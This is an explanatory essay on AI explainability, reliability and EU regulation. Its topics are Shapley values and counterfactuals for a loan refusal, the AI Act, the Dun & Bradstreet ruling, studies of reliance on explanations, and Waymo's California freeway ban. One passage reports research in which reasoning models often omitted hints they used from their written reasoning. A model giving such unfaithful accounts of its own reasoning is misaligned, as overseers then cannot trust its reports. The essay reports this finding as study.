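If the engineer changes income first, the score falls by 10 points, from 70 to 60. If he changes it after debt, the score falls by 18, from 62 to 44. The Shapley value of income is the average of these two effects, a loss of 14 points. Changing debt lowers the score by 8 or 16 points, depending on the order, for an average loss of 12. The two values add up to the 26-point gap between the woman and the typical applicant.

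With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the woman's values and the rest have the reference values, so the square bracket contains the effect of adding input i to that set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula averages the effect of adding input i over every possible order of the inputs. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates this average. It also averages over many reference applicants instead of using one.

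Engineers like this method partly because Shapley proved that it is the only way to divide the total that satisfies four reasonable conditions. The conditions are that the values add up to the total, an input that never makes a difference gets zero, two inputs that always have the same effect get the same value, and when two scoring rules are added together, each input's value is the sum of its values under the two rules.

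But the applicant can't tell from these numbers what to do. If she reduced her debt to the typical €5,000, her score would rise by 16 points to 60 and she would get the loan. She might take the 12 points for debt to be what she would gain, which would bring her to 56, one point short. The values also don't show the rule that doubles the deduction for people who earn less than €35,000, because the method divides the rule's effect between income and debt. Without that rule she would have scored 57 and passed.

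### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation of the same refusal might be "You would have received the loan if you had owed €6,500 instead of €13,000." In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result in future. They don't require the bank to reveal its formula or the applicant to understand it.

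She would also have received the loan if she had earned €35,000 and owed the same amount. A program that looks for the smallest change in euros, or the smallest percentage change, would choose the explanation about income. But she may find it much easier to pay off a debt than to get a €5,000 rise. Which counterfactual is useful therefore depends on facts about her life that the program probably doesn't have.

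Both counterfactuals also leave out most of the calculation. The one about debt doesn't mention income, even though her income is the reason each €1,000 of debt lowered her score by two points. Neither is a promise, since the bank may change the program before she applies again. And she can't tell from either whether it was reasonable to deduct so much for debt.

### Why valid explanations disagree

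The Shapley values rank income first, while the counterfactual may change only debt. Both are correct, because the Shapley values divide up the gap between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's, while the counterfactual describes one way to reach the pass mark.

Two sets of Shapley values can also conflict. Suppose another engineer compares the woman with a typical first-time borrower, who earns €36,000 and owes €3,000. This person also scores 70, so the gap is still 26 points. But income's Shapley value is now 11 points and debt's is 15, which reverses their order. Both engineers have done the arithmetic correctly for the same program and the same applicant.

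American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The official commentary on the rule, Regulation B, has long accepted more than one way to find these reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and the lender can lawfully send either set.

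Engineers face a further choice when inputs are related. People with low incomes may seldom have large debts, so some combinations in the table might describe very few real applicants. Some versions of the method avoid such combinations by following the statistical relationships in the data, but they can assign importance to an input that the program never uses.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six explanation methods to models trained on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Data scientists usually settled these conflicts with improvised rules of thumb. This may do little harm when an engineer is looking for a fault and can try several methods, but it is more serious in a dispute. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial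 Contexts* that the company that made the decision also chooses the explanation method, and has an interest in choosing one that makes the decision look good. A bank could honestly calculate several explanations and send the applicant the one she is least likely to contest.

### Notice and instructions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for notice, documentation and reasons. The rules on notice are the furthest advanced. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Chatbot providers must ensure that people learn at the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters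 of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control.

Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. For systems already on the market in August, this duty began on 2 December 2026. Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

The chatbot rule doesn't help the rejected borrower, because the Commission excludes systems that work in the background without direct contact with people. Other rules give her some notice. The GDPR already requires companies to disclose fully automated decisions with significant effects, and the AI Act will later require deployers of listed high-risk systems to tell people when those systems make or help make decisions about them. But the required notice can contain very little information. For example, a company that uses emotion recognition must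 tell people that the system is operating, though according to the Commission it doesn't have to tell them why.

When a bank uses a high-risk system to assess a borrower, Article 13 requires documentation for the bank, not the borrower. The European Commission's online text, *Article 13*, requires the provider to make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that may reduce accuracy or create risks, and the measures for human oversight. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people.

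The Article doesn't specify an explanation method. The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider might comply by using Shapley values, counterfactuals or, if the model is simple enough, neither. European standards bodies are still drafting the transparency standard that is supposed to add detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

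Whether a system is transparent enough under Article 13 depends partly on the people who use it. An engineer can confirm that Shapley values appear on a loan officer's screen, but somebody has to test loan officers to find out whether they can interpret the values.

The EU has postponed Article 13 along with other duties for high-risk systems, so it won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also exempts systems that were on the market before that date from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs a credit program next year and leaves its design unchanged could therefore avoid Article 13 for as long as it keeps the program.

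### A phone contract for ten euros a month

For now, a rejected borrower in the EU depends mainly on data protection law. The leading judgment is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

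Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weighting, and it sent her a score. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough. The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation. CK went back to court. The Vienna judges noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although she had been denied a ten-euro contract because of the agency's actual assessment.

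The judges appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell CK. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the information was accurate. An engineer with all of this could probably reproduce CK's score and would have little reason to ask for more.

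The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires that much. The CJEU first compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch text uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian text a word for "relevant", while the English and German words can suggest both that information is valuable and that people can understand it. The Court held that these meanings complement one another. It then considered the purpose of the right, which is to help people subject to an automated decision give their point of view and contest the result. They can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. CK therefore had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced for her.

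The CJEU held that a company doesn't meet this standard by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company has to describe the procedure it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the Court only suggested it and didn't require any particular method.

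The Court objected to complexity, not to mathematics as such. The loan program in the earlier example uses a rule that can be described in a few sentences, so a bank could perhaps satisfy the Court by sending a customer that rule and her own figures. This would be unlikely to work for a model with hundreds of inputs. The Court also did not treat the formula as irrelevant. CK's difficulty was partly that she had received a simple explanation that seemed to be false, and no one can check such an explanation without access to the calculation behind it.

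The ruling on trade secrets provides a way to do this. Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that its secrets excused it from telling CK anything further, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal its secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge could examine the full formula and allow CK only a summary. CK would have to trust the judge's comparison of the two, which is better than having to trust the company.

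The GDPR right is limited to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee pass on the result. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other information, the right may not apply.

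### Article 86 and the decision as a whole

The AI Act partly fills this gap. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the deployer based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence where it does.

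Shapley values explain a program's score, but the borrower may need to know whether the loan officer looked at anything else, could overrule the program, or refused everyone below 57 points. Only the bank can explain that, and it may in turn depend on the provider for an explanation of the score.

It is unclear whether anybody can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendment didn't change its start date, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system before then. A borrower could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right. The amending regulation doesn't settle the question, and the exception for older systems may exclude many of them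 from Article 86 even after 2027.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wants the Commission to interpret the right broadly. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that, after Dun & Bradstreet, an explanation must let people recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it. The explanation could include signs that the data were biased or that nobody supervised the system. BEUC also recommends that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

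BEUC correctly argues that a right to complain is of little use to someone who doesn't know what went wrong. But an explanation of a single decision is a poor way to detect biased data, because the bias may show only in the group statistics that Wachter and colleagues want courts to use. A regulator can demand those statistics more easily than a rejected borrower can.

### What explanations do to the people who use them

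Loan officers, doctors and other professionals have to decide whether to follow a program's advice. An explanation should help them accept good advice and reject bad advice, but in several experiments explanations mainly helped people accept good advice.

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited about 1,600 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered questions from the American law school admission test. All but the control groups had help from an AI system that was roughly as accurate as they were. Some saw only its recommendation and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a written argument. People with AI help could do better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to this improvement. They made participants more likely to accept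 a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Some of the explanations came from human experts, so the result wasn't due only to poor explanation software.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether users notice a model's mistakes more readily when it is simple and they can see exactly how it works. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms. Some could see how much each feature added to the price, while for others the model was a black box. The predictions were identical in every version.

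Participants who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and participants who saw a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as greatly overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded people. In a later experiment, they drew attention to the unusual features of such apartments, and participants who saw the model's workings no longer did worse.

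These participants were not estate agents, and a professional who used the same model every day might well learn its weaknesses. Even so, the experiments cast doubt on the assumption that seeing how a model computes makes supervision effective. A provider could meet an engineer's standard for interpretability and leave loan officers less able to catch a serious error.

Language models' explanations are written in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a table of numbers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Supporting explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models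 Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that users overestimated how often models were right, and that longer explanations increased users' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between users' confidence and the models' accuracy narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

A model's explanation may also be a poor record of how it reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and examined cases where two models used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

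Explanations can also reduce reliance on bad advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 731 people mazes to solve with a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard, explanations that made the answer easy to check reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. Participants seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves. This fits the finding on language models, since a source or a contradiction also gives the reader something to check. Highlighting words in a beer review doesn't make checking easier, because the reader still has to read the review to find out whether the reviewer liked the beer.

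All these experiments tested people who were using a system's advice, so they are more relevant to Article 13 and human oversight than to the rights of a rejected borrower. The borrower needs to find a mistake or an unlawful reason, rather than decide whether to rely on the program, and she knows some things that a loan officer doesn't, such as whether she owes €13,000. An explanation that doesn't make the loan officer more accurate could still show her that the bank has confused her with somebody else.

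### Can one explanation serve everyone?

A good argument for giving engineers, courts and the public the same explanation is that a company that prepares a separate one for each can tell each audience something convenient. CK received information that suggested good credit, while the phone company acted on an assessment that suggested the opposite. A single explanation would at least have made the discrepancy easier to notice.

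Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should use models simple enough for people to follow. Rudin thinks such models are often as accurate as complicated ones on data with meaningful inputs, such as income and debt. The model itself then serves as the explanation, so an engineer can test the loan program's rule, a judge can examine it, and an applicant can work out her score with a pencil. The lender no longer has to choose among conflicting attribution methods, but must still choose which reasons to mention in a letter. This approach helps much less with language or medical images, where no comparably simple model performs as well.

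The argument against giving everyone the same explanation is that the three audiences have different tasks. The expert in Vienna needed the formula to check the agency's account, while the CJEU found that a complex formula wouldn't let CK contest anything. A loan officer reading fifty applications wants to quickly spot the unusual one, and the apartment experiments suggest that showing her the whole calculation could make that harder. Companies also have some legitimate secrets, which they can show to a court without showing them to every customer.

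It seems better to require different but consistent explanations for different audiences. An engineer debugging the loan program needs the table of scores. A judge hearing a discrimination claim would want to know about the double deduction for people who earn less than €35,000, especially if more women than men earn less than that. Neither the Shapley values nor the counterfactuals state that rule. The borrower can do the most with a letter telling her which figures the bank used, what would have changed the result, and who will read her objection. These explanations all describe the same calculation, so someone with access to it can check them against one another. But that takes a regulator or judge with time and expert help, and few customers will go to court over ten euros a month, as CK did.

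## How reliable is reliable enough, and by whose measure?

A bank can clearly explain why it refused an applicant and still be wrong to refuse them. How often a system fails seems easier to measure than how fair or transparent it is, since engineers have counted the failures of bridges, brakes and lifts for generations. But counting failures doesn't establish which ones matter or how many are too many, and engineers, courts and the public often disagree about both.

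### Accuracy, robustness and consistency

Accuracy usually means the share of a system's outputs that are correct. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when conditions change, for example when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the images look slightly different. Reliability, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary that the US standards institute uses, means doing what is required without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A system that is accurate on average may still be unreliable if it fails at some point during a run of uses.

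*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes a common way to measure robustness. Engineers test a model on ordinary data and on altered data, then compare its accuracy. A smaller drop means a more robust model. By this measure, a model whose accuracy falls from 60 to 59 per cent is more robust than one whose accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent, though few people would prefer the first model.

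The result also depends on the metric. Suppose a hospital tests a program on 1,000 scans from its old machine and 1,000 from its new one, and 50 scans in each set show a tumour:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found, out of 50 | 45 | 25 |
| False alarms, out of 950 healthy scans | 20 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.5% | 97.0% |

The program found 90 per cent of the tumours on the old machine but finds half of them on the new one. It still looks very robust by overall accuracy, which drops by only half a point because fifteen fewer false alarms offset most of the twenty extra missed tumours.

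Averages can hide inconsistency too. If a program is right 97 per cent of the time and each try is independent, the chance that ten tries all succeed is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. If an office uses the program for a ten-step job in which every step has to be right, roughly one job in four will contain a mistake.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this effect on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran 18 language models six times on each of 544 questions, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. The stricter measure also widened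 small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 when all 16 answers had to be right.

If errors were independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 out of 16 about 61 per cent of the time. The best models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

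These two kinds of error need different remedies. A company can often catch an erratic error by running the program several times and comparing the answers. Repetition won't catch an error that the program makes every time, but testers are more likely to find it, and the company can then warn users about it in the instructions. The difference also matters to job applicants, because an erratic hiring program spreads its mistakes among them, while one that errs consistently may reject the same good candidate every time she applies.

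Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the error rates they report don't describe everyday use. Individual human testers answered 91 per cent of the original questions in the final set correctly, below the best models' score on a single try. Nobody asked the same person the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent.

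People and models struggled with different tasks. In the wider pool of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had most trouble with tasks that people found easy, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. An employee who checks a model's answers to the questions she would find difficult may therefore be checking the wrong ones.

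Reliability also depends on how a company runs a model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35 per cent on the strict measure at low reasoning effort and 68 per cent at the highest effort. A company that buys the model because of the higher score, then runs it at low effort to save money, gets a much less reliable product than it expected.

### What a clean test record proves

A system that has never failed a test may still fail in use. Suppose it passes n independent tests and its true failure rate is p. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on the failure rate, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

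(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. A hundred tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, and a thousand with a rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, engineers need about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

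This is a 95 per cent upper bound, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The chance that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the engineers knew about the system beforehand.

The tests have to resemble the cases the system will handle in use, and the system has to stay the same after testing. If the developer updates the software every month, earlier test results apply only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

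Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can establish its injury rate in far fewer miles.

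### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Article contains no numbers, and the standards that should supply the detail are still in draft.

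According to Nolte and colleagues, the Act never defines accuracy and leaves the choice of metric to the provider. The provider of the tumour program could therefore truthfully declare 97 per cent accuracy in its instructions. A regulator might well decide that a program that misses half of all tumours isn't appropriately accurate, but it would first have to ask what share of tumours the program misses.

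Nolte and colleagues also notice that "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" seem to set different standards. They read the second phrase as explaining the first, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one. But they add that providers must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, must balance robustness against the Act's other requirements, and need only reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. With so many qualifications, it's hard to see what "as possible" still requires. The reference to the state of the art may matter more in practice, because a level of robustness that is appropriate in 2028 could be too low a few years later.

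The requirement to perform consistently is no clearer. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a system might count as consistent if its accuracy varies little over time. A program that is right 70 per cent of the time every month would pass that test. So would one that is right 97 per cent of the time every month but answers the same question differently from one hour to the next, the problem that Kelly and colleagues measured. A lawyer could argue that such erratic answers are among the "inconsistencies" to which a system must be resilient, a reading that the Article's wording allows but does not require.

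Engineers use "adversarial robustness" to mean a model's resistance to inputs designed to mislead it, whereas the Act places deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. A provider that publishes a robustness score should therefore say whether the score covers deliberate attacks.

Most engineering research tests models, but Article 15 applies to whole systems and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make them robust. If a model makes mistakes in 3 per cent of cases and a second check catches nine-tenths of them, mistakes remain in only 0.3 per cent. But a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed on the same variant, though most of them handled the other three well. A person might be a better check on a model that miscounts objects, and a simple rule might be better still if the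 task allows one.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

If a system injures someone, a court may have to decide whether it was defective. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage that defective products cause, even if they weren't careless. After a correction in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line.

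The new directive explicitly covers software, and its recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It allows compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or to data that people don't use professionally. A rejected borrower can't claim under it, because neither discrimination nor a purely financial loss triggers liability by itself.

Under Article 7 of the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions, how people will foreseeably use it, and its ability to keep learning after sale. A recital calls for an "objective analysis" of the safety that the public at large, rather than any particular person, is entitled to expect.

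The test works this way because a person's legal protection shouldn't depend on how optimistic they are. One tenant may expect a lift to fall, while her neighbour assumes that no lift could ever hurt him. If the cable snaps, the court asks how safe a passenger lift ought to be, and both tenants are entitled to that level of safety.

A poll of all the tenants wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would show what people expect, and the directive's test is what they are *entitled* to expect. People may expect too much because they don't know what is technically possible, or too little because they are used to software that crashes. If actual expectations decided the case, a manufacturer could reduce its liability by persuading customers to expect very little. The recitals prevent a version of this, because under them a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing every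 conceivable danger in a warning.

Evidence of what the public believes can still matter, because a court has to consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people would foreseeably use it. If a carmaker's advertisements led most drivers to believe they could safely take their eyes off the road, a survey showing this would be relevant. But the judges would treat the survey as one piece of evidence, and the majority's opinion wouldn't determine whether the car was defective or safe.

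The directive doesn't specify whether a court should compare a self-driving car with a careful human driver, an average one or another self-driving car. It does prevent a court from finding a product defective just because a better one exists. A good average record would help the manufacturer but may not be enough. A lift that is safer than the stairs on average could still be defective if its doors sometimes open between floors.

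The technical and legal tests connect at some points. If a claimant shows that a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, a breach of it could probably trigger this presumption. Meeting the requirement protects the manufacturer less, because a product can comply with every specific rule and still be less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Compliance with the law is a defence only if the manufacturer proves that it caused the defect.

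If an injured person shows that a defect is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, particularly because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence, which might include the number of tumours the program missed on the new machine.

### How safe does the public want machines to be?

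Surveys suggest that people want self-driving cars to be considerably safer than human drivers. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, attribute part of this demand to most drivers' belief that they drive better than average. A car that is somewhat safer than the average driver therefore seems to them less safe than their own driving.

Two earlier studies reached similar conclusions. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or ordinary cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary cars to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. Michael Nees surveyed American drivers the same year and found that most would ride in a self-driving car,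 buy one or allow it on public roads only if it was safer than they believed themselves to be.

Four to five times as safe means 75 to 80 per cent less risk. This figure is useful, but it is not a stable public threshold. The respondents were judging hypothetical risks, and the same study produced both "four to five times" and "a hundred times", depending on whether people said what they would tolerate or what they would like.

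It's less clear whether people punish machines more for the same mistake. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that participants judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a human did, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) got a different result for cars that a person and a machine control together. Participants blamed whichever one made an error, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

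An older series of experiments may explain some of the harshness. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when the algorithm was more accurate overall. This is a poor way to choose a forecaster, but a single mistake can be more informative about a machine than about a person. If one copy of a program fails, every other copy will probably fail in the same situation, whereas one driver's lapse reveals little about other drivers.

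### Waymo's crash record and California's freeway ban

In autumn 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo lost its permission to drive on California's freeways, despite very good safety figures. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the ban with the company's own analysis, which covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes. Together the two figures imply that Waymo's cars had roughly 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

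A company has an interest in a result like this, but independent evidence also favours Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The gap varied widely between cities. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

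If the public's threshold really were a reduction of 75 to 80 per cent, Waymo would meet it by its own figures and in Phoenix, narrowly miss it in Los Angeles, and miss it by a wide margin in San Francisco. The comparison is rough, because the survey and the crash studies measured different risks. But it shows that a company and its critics could accept the same threshold and still disagree about which figure to compare with it.

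On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports the department's reasons. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and on Highway 280 a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective measures. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had involved no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

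Both judgements could be correct, because they concern different things. Waymo counted injuries across all the driving in its analysis and compared the total with the number human drivers would have caused. The department judged one recurring failure in one kind of place to be dangerous even though nobody had been hurt. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, but the road workers in that lane may have escaped injury only by luck.

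Waymo's total mileage can reveal little about safety near construction closures, as the bound on failure rates shows. Suppose, for illustration, that one mile in 10,000 runs through or beside a closure. Waymo's 271 million miles would then include about 27,000 such miles. Even if the cars had injured nobody on them, the 95 per cent upper bound would be 3/27,000, or about 110 injury crashes per million miles. The human average implied by Waymo's figures is a little under 4. A perfect record near closures would therefore be compatible with a much higher injury rate there than human drivers have on ordinary roads. The mileage count also ended in June, months before the ban.

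A serious argument against the department's decision is that a regulator that counts only the machine's mistakes could make the roads more dangerous. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways too, passengers who now make the same journeys with human drivers will have more crashes. But this argument depends on the crash rate on freeways, which the overall figure of 82 per cent doesn't show. The ban also applied only to freeways, so the cars could still drive on city streets.

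The public had little of this information, but many people saw a video of a driverless car trying to get past the police, a mistake a sober human driver would hardly ever make. It's reasonable to take this as a sign that the car hadn't recognised what was happening, and to wonder what else it might miss. But a video can't show how often such mistakes happen, and nobody films the crashes that a more attentive driver avoids.

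Waymo could address the department's concern directly by publishing how many closures its cars meet and how many they enter. Another 100 million miles of ordinary driving with few injuries would improve its average but wouldn't show how often its cars enter closures. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems.

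## Can a standard turn a legal duty into a technical test?

California restricted Waymo's cars after they made mistakes on the road. The EU wants providers to settle most questions about a high-risk AI system before anyone uses it, and relies on technical standards to set out how. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985.

For example, European law requires that a lift not respond to its buttons when its load exceeds the rated value. An engineer can't test this until someone decides how sensitive the overload detector has to be. The European standard for lifts requires the lift to detect an overload by the time the load is 10 per cent over the rated value, or 75 kilograms over in a small lift. An inspector can then test the lift by loading it with weights and pressing a button.

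The AI Act's duty to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy is harder to turn into a test than a lift's load limit. A lift inspector and a tenant will agree on what the load weighs, and the tenant is unlikely to mind whether the tolerance is 10 per cent or 12. Employers and job applicants have no such agreement about the errors of a program that ranks applicants.

### From Article 17 to the Official Journal

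EN 18286, a standard on quality management, is the first to go through the whole process for the AI Act. It started from Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting.

The European Commission asks standards organisations to write a standard that covers such a requirement. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Experts in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, write the drafts. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers. They help the experts understand the Act, but they don't vote or draft.

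Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The committee revises the text and the members vote on it. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

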